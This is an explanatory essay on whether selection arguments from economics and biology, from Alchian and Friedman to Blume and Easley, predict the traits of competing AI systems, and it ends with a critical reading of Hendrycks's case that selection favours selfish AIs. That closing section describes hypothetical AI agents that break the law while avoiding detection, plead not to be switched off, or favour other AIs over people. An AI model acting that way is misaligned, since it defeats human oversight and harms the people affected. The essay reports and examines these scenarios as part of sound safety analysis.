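# Whether selection arguments predict the traits of competing AI systems

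## What did Alchian claim that selection lets us predict?

A selection argument is a way of predicting the traits of a competition's survivors from what the competition rewards, without knowing what any competitor wants or intends. Biologists reason like this about organisms. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian applied the same reasoning to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, and some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to AI systems that compete for users, money and computing power. A trait is any measurable feature that can differ between competitors, such as how many workers a firm employs per machine or how often an AI system acts without asking.

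An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. An AI agent is a model running in a loop in which it plans a step towards some task, acts through software tools, and adjusts its plan to the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the software around the model as a harness, which can make the agent wait for a person's approval, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. A developer is the company or group that trains a model or builds an agent from one. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and may be different from the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists developers and deployers separately among those who share responsibility for managing an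 agent's risks. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify.

### A rule that names no action

Economics textbooks of Alchian's day assumed that a firm hires workers until one more would add more to its costs than to its revenue. In 1946 the economist Richard Lester argued in print that real managers don't do this, and another economist, Fritz Machlup, argued that they do. In *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty*, Alchian (2006) recalled telling his students that both men should have read Darwin, because what matters is whether an action has survival value, not how the manager chose it. His colleague Stephen Enke pressed him to write the point up, and Milton Friedman sent him an encouraging reply from the *Journal of Political Economy*.

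Alchian also had a practical reason to distrust textbook theory. According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008), he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force, on the formulas that contractors used to forecast how much labour an aeroplane would take to build. For a run of 1,000 planes, the forecasts were wrong by 25 per cent on average. If two plans differ in cost by less than that, the planner cannot calculate which is cheaper.

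Alchian made this a general objection in his 1950 paper. Under certainty each action has one outcome, so "maximise profit" picks out an action. Under uncertainty each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads overlap. In an invented example, one product line will either earn $100,000 or lose $20,000, at even odds, and another will earn either $30,000 or $40,000, also at even odds. The first has the higher average ($40,000 against $35,000) but does worse half the time. Alchian called questions like "which one maximises profit?" nonsensical. A manager can prefer one spread to the other, but that choice depends on a preference about risk. Choosing the higher average doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the spread. "The largest profit the firm could have made" is a meaningful quantity after the event, but nobody can use it to decide what to do beforehand.

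### Survivors without motives

Alchian looked at which firms survive instead of asking how their managers decide. Firms that realise positive profits survive, whether those profits came from calculation, habit or accident. Firms that make losses run out of money and disappear.

Alchian distinguished *adaptation*, in which a firm adjusts itself to its circumstances, from *adoption*, in which firms already differ and the ones that suit their circumstances survive. Adoption in this sense doesn't require anyone to choose. His first illustration is a plant on the sunny side of a building. Leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, so the plant ends up where the light is, and an onlooker might mistakenly think it had moved there on purpose.

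Alchian's argument rests mostly on his second illustration. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and only an economist watching from outside knows which. He can say with certainty that before long the only people still travelling will be on that road, without knowing anything about their plans. Those travellers were merely lucky, though we might be tempted to call them wise or efficient. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, some of the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes completely even though no traveller has changed route.

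The economist's prediction required him to know which road had petrol, and it required at least one traveller to have chosen that road. If every traveller had chosen another, the correct prediction would have been that none would remain. Alchian stated the same two requirements for markets in general. The analyst must know the conditions of survival, and the participants must vary enough for selection to work. He then asserted in a single sentence, without evidence, that both requirements were met.

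Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages, in a direct answer to Lester. In his example, wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says he does not adjust his workforce when wages change. Alchian said these replies would not refute the textbook prediction that higher wages lead to less labour per unit of capital, because firms that use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and so a better chance of surviving.

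In a hypothetical industry, fifty labour-heavy firms and fifty machine-heavy firms all produce the same output. Each labour-heavy firm uses 10 workers and 5 machines, and each machine-heavy firm uses 6 workers and 10 machines. A worker costs $100 and a machine costs $80, so each firm spends $1,400. The wage then rises to $120.

| | Workers per machine | Cost before | Cost after | Profit if sales bring in $1,550 |
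|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-heavy firm | 2.0 | $1,400 | $1,600 | −$50 |
| Machine-heavy firm | 0.6 | $1,400 | $1,520 | +$30 |

If half of the labour-heavy firms close, the industry average falls from 1.3 workers per machine to about 1.07, even though every surviving manager told the investigator the truth.

### What the prediction covers

Alchian claimed that selection lets us predict the make-up of a population of firms. He said explicitly that no particular firm has to change for the prediction to hold. The prediction is about the "representative firm", a term he borrowed from the economist Alfred Marshall. He used it to mean a list of averages, one for each quality of the firms in the industry, which need not describe any real company. In his example of the travellers, we can predict which road the ones who keep going will be on, but not which travellers they will be.

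The prediction is also a comparison between environments. Alchian's economist can say which types of firm would be more viable under one set of conditions than under another, even if those conditions never arise. This is weaker than forecasting what will happen next. In the wage example, suppose all the firms began with far fewer workers per machine than would have been cheapest, even at the new wage. Firms with more workers per machine would then still have lower costs, and the average ratio would go up after wages rose. A forecast that it would fall would be wrong, but the comparative claim would still be true, because the ratio would go up by less than if wages had stayed the same. Alchian recognised this problem, and wrote that how confidently an economist can predict the effect of a tax or a minimum wage depends on how close firms were to the best arrangement beforehand.

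Physics is as good a parallel to Alchian's argument as biology. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule, and Alchian remarked in a footnote that atoms do not know the laws of nature. Levallois argues that Alchian relied mainly on this statistical idea and that the Darwinian language was secondary. Alchian's 1953 reply to the economist Edith Penrose is good evidence for this. Penrose had objected to using biology to explain firms, and Alchian answered that his theory stood without the analogy, which he had added because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help.

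After setting out the extreme case in which firms have no foresight at all, Alchian added purposeful behavior. Managers imitate whatever successful firms appear to have in common, which is how he explained conventional mark-ups and "orthodox" accounting ratios. Some imitate badly and find something better by accident, which others then copy. Firms also innovate deliberately. Imitation and innovation change which variants firms try, but which variants last still depends on whether the firms using them make a positive profit.

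### How much the survivors can tell us

A firm needs positive profit to survive, and to earn it the firm only has to be better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which someone wins even if everyone loafs. If the other firms in an industry waste a third of their materials, a firm that wastes a quarter will do very well. So an observer who knows exactly what a market rewards can rank its firms without knowing how good the best one is.

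Luck weakens the inference further, because a firm could last a century by chance. Alchian illustrated this with a thought experiment from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and that if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years.

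The chance that a fair game has not yet come level after $n$ tosses is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. For a million pairs of players, that gives about 80 surviving pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand, slightly below Alchian's figures but of the same order. Because the chance falls only with the square root of the number of tosses, waiting a hundred times as long removes only nine-tenths of the remaining players. None of the survivors has any skill. Alchian concluded that we can infer nothing from a firm's age until we know how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He added that the real world might contain fewer old firms than chance alone would produce.

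Alchian thought firms could find the best policy by trial and error only under two conditions. A firm must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, which means comparing its result with what other actions would have brought. Each step toward the best position must also improve on the last. He illustrated this second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but might first have to go down to reach the top of the mound. He thought the evidence that business life meets these conditions was "overwhelmingly unfavorable". In a changing environment the first condition fails, because last year's result and this year's come from different circumstances and can't be compared. The firm can then learn whether its policy was tolerable, but not whether it was the best. Selection across a whole population can still work when individual learning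 cannot, but it also needs time. Alchian expected new types of firm to dominate only if the new conditions lasted "very long" (his quotation marks), and he did not say how long that was.

His last caveat is the one most easily lost. How common a type of behaviour becomes depends on two probabilities, that somebody tries it and that it survives once tried. The first of these is the *supply of variants*. In symbols, if a share $a_i$ of firms try type $i$ and a fraction $s_i$ of those survive, the type's share among the survivors is

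$$q_i = \frac{a_i s_i}{\sum_j a_j s_j}.$$

Suppose one firm in a hundred tries a policy with a 90 per cent chance of survival, and the other ninety-nine follow one with a 30 per cent chance. On average, firms with the better policy would make up just under 3 per cent of the survivors, so an observer who looked only at what the market rewards would wrongly expect that policy to be typical. Alchian saw plenty of reason to think that a policy's chance of being tried is related to its chance of survival, since managers try things because they expect them to work. But he doubted that the relation was close enough for an economist to ignore the chance of being tried.

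### Friedman's stronger version

Three years later Milton Friedman used selection to support a bolder claim. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) quotes his argument that over a wide range of circumstances firms behave *as if* they were rationally maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. Like expert billiard players, managers do this without solving the equations. But a firm whose behaviour did not come close to maximising returns, for whatever reason, would be unlikely to stay in business for long, so an economist may treat the survivors as maximisers.

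With Friedman's premise an economist can work out the best policy on paper and expect to find it in the market. With Alchian's he cannot, since nobody may have tried the best policy. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, put it bluntly: if no firm maximises profits, selection cannot produce one that does. The bridge between the two positions is an assumption about how hard firms compete. Enke, the colleague who had talked Alchian into publishing, supplied it in 1951. In the long run and under active competition, he argued, only firms that have almost or completely optimised will earn enough to survive. (Later theorists found that this holds in some model economies and fails in others.)

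Writers have conflated the two claims ever since, often under Alchian's name. Manne and Zywicki, for example, accurately report Alchian's point about positive profits, but then conclude that economists can model firms effectively as profit-maximisers. From this they argue that a firm's survival is some evidence that its odd-looking habits are efficient, and a reason for regulators to hesitate. Borel's coin-tossing example gives reason to doubt that survival is even some evidence of efficiency, unless we know how many firms with the same habits have failed.

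Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, holds that Alchian carefully rejected the thesis named after him, and that economists accepted Friedman's reading of him without checking it. Rosolino Candela made the same complaint on Econlib in 2021. Levallois disagrees, and reads Alchian as arguing in the 1950 paper that competition would eventually fill an industry with maximising firms. The paper gives this reading some support, since Alchian wrote that survival conditions may push the surviving firms *toward* an optimum that none of them can know. Alchian's later recollection supports it more strongly, because he described competition as evolving toward the fittest, "whom economists characterize as profit maximizers".

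Kay's reading of the 1950 paper is better supported. Alchian warns in the conclusion that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the action perfect foresight would have chosen, because success can come only from among the actions firms have tried. The paper therefore supports the claim that selection pushes firms in some direction, but not the stronger claim that they will reach that ideal action. Anyone who applies "Alchian's argument" to another subject, including AI, should decide which claim they are borrowing, because the stronger one requires much more to be true.

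### Lewontin's three conditions

Alchian left open what, in general, a population must be like for selection to change it. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the answer that most later writers start from. He reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential success, or differential fitness).
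3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (heredity).

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. These conditions do not require genes. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would also work, and that the principles apply to any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability, from molecules to ecosystems. The entities do not have to compete for scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are already under selection.

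One of his examples, an experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube, shows how much the outcome of selection depends on the environment. A mutant RNA and the ordinary kind both doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other. When the researchers added a chemical that hinders copying to the same two kinds of RNA, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary kind every 4.1. At those rates, while the raw materials last, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA grows about 40,000-fold in an hour.

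Firms clearly vary and differ in success, but heredity is harder to find. The travellers from Chicago have none, since they start out different and go through selection only once, when those without petrol stop. For the longer run, Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of genetic inheritance, with innovation standing in for mutation and positive profit for natural selection. But he never made clear what inside a firm keeps its behaviour the same from one year to the next, or how faithfully one firm can copy another. Levallois notes that critics from Penrose onwards considered this a serious weakness.

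Whether new firms copy survivors makes a large difference when only one firm in a hundred tries the good policy. If new firms copy survivors in proportion to their numbers, the policy's odds against its rival triple with every round of selection, and by the fifth round it accounts for about 70 per cent of survivors. If new firms choose their policies afresh, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of choosing the good one, the policy accounts for just under 3 per cent of each new cohort's survivors after their first test, however many cohorts came before.

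## When do markets select the behaviour that theory predicts?

Copying a surviving firm helps only if the cause of its success lasts. If every firm picked its policy at random each January, last year's survivors would be no more likely than new firms to pick a good one this year. After 1950, economists worked out what else must be true for competition to change an industry, and for an observer to predict the direction of that change.

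### Penrose's objections

Penrose criticised the selection argument in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them deliberately. She thought Alchian could not even assume competition without also assuming motives, since firms compete because somebody wants the profit.

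She also had a political worry. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, shows that she had read the historian Richard Hofstadter on social Darwinism, and that she quoted from his book John D. Rockefeller's defence of big business as "merely a survival of the fittest". She feared that talk of natural selection would make the growth of firms look inevitable and draw attention away from public policy. (Late in life she became much friendlier to evolutionary economics.)

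Alchian replied that his theory stood without the biology, which answered Penrose's complaint about analogies but not her objection that firms change the environment that decides their survival. Penrose observed that uncertainty drives firms to act directly on its cause. A manufacturer unsure of its steel supply, for example, might buy a steelworks. This would be like letting the travellers in Alchian's story about leaving Chicago build petrol stations. To forecast which firms will survive, economists would then have to account for every reaction to the first change, and the reactions to those reactions. Penrose thought economists knew far too little about these reactions to say what the eventual conditions of survival would be.

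### Rules that last and profits that firms reinvest

Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, takes Penrose's doubts about random behaviour to imply that a selection argument needs an equivalent of genes, because selection takes time and a firm must keep behaving in the same way long enough to be harmed by it. The economist Sidney Winter supplied a candidate in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) by separating a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, such as "charge 20 per cent more than cost". The rule stays the same from year to year while the action changes with circumstances.

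Competition acts on what firms do, not on the rule behind it. For example, two firms might sell the same product in separate towns. In each town the number of buyers falls in a straight line as the price rises, and reaches zero at $14. The product costs $10 to make, so the most profitable price is $12, halfway between $10 and $14. One firm calculates that price, and the other reaches it by adding 20 per cent to cost. They earn the same profit, so competition favours neither. If the cost then rises to $12, the first firm charges $13, while the second charges $14.40 and sells nothing because its price is above $14.

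Winter showed that an industry can settle into a state where the remaining firms all just break even, so none grows or shrinks. A firm with a poor decision rule then survives if the rule happens to call for the right action at the current price. A large change in conditions might expose the poor rule, but only if the new conditions lasted long enough for the firm to fail.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson called such rules "routines". Some routines run daily operations, some govern investment, and some change other routines. In their model, firms reinvest their profits, so a more profitable firm grows faster and its routines account for more of the industry's output. Firms end up behaving as if they maximised profit, as Friedman said they would. But as Blume and Easley point out, the model keeps prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology,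 which guarantees that one kind of firm is always the fittest. Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable rule might change with market conditions.

Growth also depends on how much of the profit the owners leave in the firm. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) analyses a model in which firms can grow only from their own earnings and each owner decides how much to take out. Survival depends on the firm's rate of return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the weight the owner puts on next year's consumption relative to this year's. The firm with the higher return therefore wins reliably only if the owners have the same discount factor. Suppose a well-run firm returns $1.10 on each dollar and its owner's discount factor is 0.90, for a product of 0.99. A worse firm returns $1.06, but its owner's discount factor is 0.95, for a product of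 about 1.01. If those figures persist, the worse firm drives out the better one.

### Growth instead of average profit

When profits are uncertain, the firm with the highest average profit may not be the one that grows fastest. In a simple example, an event happens with probability 0.6, and a bookmaker pays double on a correct bet either way. Two bettors stake all their wealth every round. The first puts 60 per cent on the event and 40 per cent against it, and the second splits 90/10.

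| | 60/40 bettor | 90/10 bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth multiplied by, if the event happens | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Wealth multiplied by, if it doesn't | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average multiple per round | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Average change in the logarithm of wealth | +0.020 | −0.291 |
| Average wealth after 100 rounds, from $1 | about $50 | about $2.8 million |
| Median wealth after 100 rounds, from $1 | $7.49 | less than a trillionth of a dollar |

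The second bettor earns more on average in every round but is almost certain to be ruined. This happens because wealth multiplies from round to round. One win and one loss leave the first bettor with $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ of the original stake, and the second with $1.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. The second bettor's enormous average comes from a few very lucky runs. To be ahead after 100 rounds, this bettor must win at least 74 of them, which has about a 1 in 400 chance of happening.

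Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so over many rounds the average change in the logarithm decides who is ahead. A bettor who puts a fraction $f$ on an event of probability $p$ has an average log growth of

$$g(f) = p\ln(2f) + (1-p)\ln\bigl(2(1-f)\bigr),$$

which is highest at $f = p$. The best split therefore matches the probabilities. Economists call this the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. Fitness, meaning the rate at which competition keeps, copies or expands a variant relative to its rivals, corresponds here to $g$ and not to the average multiple.

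Blume and Easley extended the result to asset markets in 1992. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they showed that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth will eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the traders who end up richest are not necessarily the best predictors.

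Firms face the same problem in a different form, because a firm that runs out of money usually closes. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, defined profit as the expected value of all the money that a firm will ever pay out to its owners, with later payments discounted. The policy that maximises profit is to pay out nothing until the firm's capital reaches a certain level, and from then on to pay out everything above that level. Beyond that point, another dollar is worth more to the owners as a payout than as protection against bad years. But because the firm's capital then never rises above that level, a run of losses can always use it all up, and eventually one does. A profit-maximising firm therefore fails with probability 1, and its expected lifetime is finite.

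A more cautious firm can last for ever. If earnings have mean $m$ and variance $v$ per year, and the firm starts with capital $y$ and pays out a constant $w$ per year, less than $m$, then its chance of never going bankrupt is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/v}.$$

A firm with average earnings of $10 million, a standard deviation of $10 million, payouts of $6 million and starting capital of $20 million has about an 80 per cent chance of lasting for ever. A profit-maximising firm in the same business has no chance of doing so, although its owners expect to get more money out of it.

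Dutta and Radner found that investors would fund some firms that don't maximise profit unless the going rate of return is as high as the best that any firm could offer. This answers a possible defence of Friedman, that investors would fund only profit-maximisers in the first place. Where the going rate is lower, a productive firm can match it without maximising profit. With enough variety among new firms, after a long time almost none of the survivors will have been profit-maximisers, even if new ones keep arriving. The result depends on bankruptcy being final, because a firm that could cheaply raise new capital after a bad run wouldn't have to close. Dutta and Radner defend this assumption only informally, by appeal to the cost of refinancing. A 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt, which Tokumaru describes, produced a similar result for a different reason. Profit-maximising firms earned the most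 but survived less well than firms following adaptive rules, because they kept almost no spare capacity for unexpected changes in demand.

### When accurate beliefs win

The two bettors faced fixed odds, but in a financial market the odds depend on the traders' own bets. Economists can say much more about which traders survive in that setting.

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) analyse a market with two possible outcomes in each period. Traders buy claims that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs, and each splits his investment according to the probabilities he believes in. The price of a claim is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose one outcome has a true probability of 0.6, one trader believes it is 0.6, another believes it is 0.9, and they start with equal wealth. A claim on that outcome initially costs 75 cents. The ratio of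 the accurate trader's wealth to the other's falls by a third each time the outcome occurs and quadruples each time it doesn't. On average, the logarithm of this ratio rises by 0.311 per period. The accurate trader therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price approaches 60 cents.

These shifts of wealth follow Bayes's rule, the formula for revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in, with traders in place of hypotheses. The market price can therefore become more accurate, but it can only settle on a belief that some trader already holds. If the two traders had believed 0.7 and 0.9, the price would have settled at 70 cents and stayed wrong.

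Sandroni proved in 2000, for one class of model economies, that if some traders have correct expectations and all are equally patient, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class. Both results require *complete markets*, in which traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event. For repeated, independent events, each trader has a survival index

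$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p_{i,k}},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability the trader gives it. The sum measures how far the beliefs are from the truth, and is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market loses everything in the long run. So patience can make up for error here too. Suppose the truth is again 0.6. A trader who believes 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.074, while a trader with perfect beliefs and a discount factor of 0.90 scores −0.105 and disappears.

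Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index, although they mattered for the bettors. Unlike the bettors, who reinvested everything, these traders also choose how much to save, so a cautious trader whose investments grow slowly can make up for it by saving more.

Complete markets matter because traders in them lose money when they are wrong. A trader who wrongly thinks some event impossible will sell claims on it for almost nothing, and loses heavily when it happens. If nobody can trade such claims, mistaken traders may keep their money, and Blume and Easley show that they may even win. Over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, and traders who see that it is overpriced spend more now and save less. This is the right choice at that price, but it shrinks their share of the wealth until it is negligible. (Another kind of exception is a market whose prices the traders can't affect,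 where overconfident traders can come to dominate.) The economist Thomas Norman notes that the results for complete markets also take the true path of the economy as given. They therefore leave out cases in which traders' beliefs change the events they are betting on, a limit close to Penrose's complaint.

### When winning changes the ranking

In their 2002 model of firms that grow from their own earnings, Blume and Easley found support for half of Friedman's argument. If the owners are equally patient, a profit-maximising firm drives out a rival that consistently earns a lower return. The other half, that the industry will end up looking like a textbook market of profit-maximisers, can be false because successful firms change prices as they grow. When a firm expands, it produces more, which lowers the price that made it successful. Likewise, the only maker of something people need can't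 disappear, however badly it is run, because the price of its product rises without limit as its output falls.

Their most striking example has four firms that turn one input into two goods, X and Y.

| Output per unit of input | Good X | Good Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Firm 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. Giving nine-tenths of the input to firm 1 and one-tenth to firm 2 would produce 0.905 of X and 0.19 of Y, which is more of both goods than firm 3 makes. A different split would produce more of both than firm 4 makes. An efficient economy would therefore use only firms 1 and 2. Yet if buyers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, firms 1 and 2 die out and only the wasteful firms remain.

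The arithmetic of the bettors explains how this can happen. When there is too much X, its price collapses and firm 1 makes a large loss. In the next period there is too much Y, and firm 2 makes the loss. Suppose that firm 1's capital is multiplied by 1.8 and then by 0.5, and firm 2's by 0.5 and then by 1.8. After two periods, each has 90 per cent of its capital left. A firm with a more even mix of products could do 5 per cent worse than the average of the two in every period and still grow by about 9 per cent per period. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide their capital sensibly and the wasteful firms would disappear. In simulations of a market that contained only firms 3 and 4, a newcomer with firm 1's better technology lost its money even when it started with a third of all the capital.

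The example requires extreme tastes. For both efficient firms to disappear, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of one good must reduce its relative consumption by only about 1 per cent. The cycles begin with less extreme tastes, when the reduction is a little under 4 per cent, and one of the wasteful firms can survive when the reduction is slightly smaller than that.

Investors with foresight could stop the cycles by moving money to whichever firm was about to do well. But when Blume and Easley added a capital market in which every investor forecast correctly, badly run firms never received any money, so there were none for selection to eliminate. When investors disagreed, a firm's survival depended on its backers' wealth, and in some examples investors with wrong forecasts grew richer and kept badly run firms going.

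### Beating a rival by earning less

In a market with few firms, one firm's choices directly affect the others' profits. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm can then improve its chances of survival by lowering its own profits, provided it lowers its rivals' profits more. He called this "spiteful" behaviour.

Two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their outputs. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and neither can earn more by changing its own output.

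| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If firm 1 raises its output to 6, its profit falls by 4 and its rival's falls by 8, so it earns less than before but more than its rival. Both firms sell at the same price and have no costs, so whichever produces more earns more, as long as the price is above zero.

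In the model in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997), each firm copies the output of whichever firm earned most in the last round, and occasionally tries something else. The firms end up at the Walrasian outcome (after the economist Léon Walras), in which price equals cost. In the example, both firms produce 6 and earn nothing. If one returned to 4, it would earn 8 while its rival earned 12, so it would then copy its rival and return to 6. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other kinds of competition, including the use of a shared resource such as a fishery and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize.

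In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that Vega-Redondo's prediction of the Walrasian outcome fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, because the firms then spend some time at every outcome in which they all act alike. But when the researchers ran the experiment with people, the Walrasian outcome still predicted the results well.

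The behaviour that a market selects depends on whom a firm has to beat. If each of the two firms had to earn 14 to stay open, raising output to 6 would close both. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many two-firm markets in which a firm must earn at least the economy-wide average profit in the long run. Collusion evolves there instead of spite, because two firms that both hold their output to 3 earn 18 each, and a firm that earns 12 to its only rival's 8 falls behind pairs elsewhere that earn 16 each. When one market has very many firms, no firm can move the price much, so there is almost no difference between earning more and earning more than one's rivals.

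### The conditions for a sound inference

Repeated competition changes the make-up of a population only if:

- **Success has a lasting cause.** Whatever made a variant succeed must stay with it, or pass to its copies, for longer than selection takes to work.
- **Success leads to growth.** The link breaks if owners withdraw the gains or outsiders keep paying for failures.
- **The variants can replace one another.** A sole supplier of something necessary survives whatever its faults.

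Even then, an observer who knows what the environment rewards can name the trait that will spread only if:

- The observer has measured long-run growth, including the risk of ruin, and not average payoff.
- The trait has made a difference under the conditions that the competitors have actually faced. Rules that lead to the same action do equally well until conditions change.
- The ranking of the variants stays the same as the winners expand and alter their surroundings.
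- The observer knows whether a variant must pass a fixed standard, beat its immediate rivals or keep up with a wider average.
- Where the trait is accurate belief, the market lets others profit from mistakes, and the accurate are at least as patient as the mistaken.

Friedman's stronger prediction is that the survivors will behave in the best possible way. For this to hold, somebody must also have tried the best behaviour and had enough capital to last until it became profitable.

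## How is the argument applied to AI systems and their developers?

Economists worked out these conditions for firms and traders. The fullest attempt to apply the argument to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Hendrycks thinks we can predict some basic traits of future AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them, just as people could predict eclipses long before they understood gravity.

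His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition among companies and armies will weaken the safety measures that people would otherwise use to decide which systems survive. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

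### Competition and safety

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's three conditions. He expects them to vary because individuals, companies and armies will want different things from them, and new systems to resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their training data and imitate rivals. He requires only some resemblance, though how much a system passes on affects how far selection can go. He also expects some systems to spread faster than others, as web browsers did. Chrome won users with features such as tabbed browsing, Internet Explorer lost them as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

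Almost any line of products meets these three conditions, so we can infer little from them about whether the result will be harmful. Browsers, for example, met all three and became faster and more secure. Hendrycks's case therefore depends on which traits competition between AI systems will favor.

He explains this with a story. Companies give AI agents broad instructions, such as "plan a new marketing campaign", along with constraints such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies change the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents have every option that the law-abiding agents have, and some others besides. If $A$ is the set of lawful plans and $B$ is the set of all plans, lawful or not, then

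$$\max_{x \in B} \text{profit}(x) \ge \max_{x \in A} \text{profit}(x),$$

because every plan in $A$ is also in $B$. An agent that can cheat may rarely do so, but it earns more on the occasions when cheating pays. Companies that use such agents grow, and their rivals copy them or lose business.

The inequality compares the best plan in each set, so having more options helps the unscrupulous company only if its agent chooses well. An agent that underestimates its chance of getting caught can do worse with more options. Customers may also care which options an agent has. For example, a bank might pay more for an agent that cannot cheat than for one that can but has not done so.

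Hendrycks imagines military leaders who believe that using autonomous weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that they are certain to lose the war if they hold back and the enemy doesn't. They might well take the risk, although both sides would be safer if neither did.

He compares successive generations of AI as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw. This history supports the claim that researchers gave up transparency to get performance. It doesn't show how much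 performance a company would give up today to keep a particular safeguard, and the premise about competition depends on that.

Hendrycks writes that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense selection will be. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) went further and called some misalignment (a mismatch between what a system does and what people want) inevitable given natural selection. But people disagree mostly about the intensity. If the market rewarded cheating only slightly and developers trained hard against it, cheating could stay rare.

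### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic behaviour as behaviour that increases the spread of somebody else's. Neither requires intent. One of his examples from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Another is the male lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals so that their mother will mate with him.

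Most of Hendrycks's AI examples are mundane. An AI that takes over a person's job is selfish by this definition, even if it doesn't know what a human is. So are AIs that plead with people not to turn them off, AIs so charming that their users would protest at losing them, and AIs that help engineers build systems that perform better but are harder to understand. Because his definition counts copies of information, not welfare, Hendrycks also calls an AI selfish if it makes sacrifices for similar AIs but not for people. A worker bee that dies defending its relatives in the hive is selfish in the same sense.

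This definition makes the premise about selfishness true almost by definition, since any trait that spreads by selection must help the systems that have it to spread. But it also covers harmless traits. Hendrycks's own list of traits likely to spread begins with being useful to the user. If schools adopt an AI tutor because it teaches well, the tutor increases its numbers only at the expense of competing tutors. The alarming part of his conclusion, that the winners will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", needs separate support.

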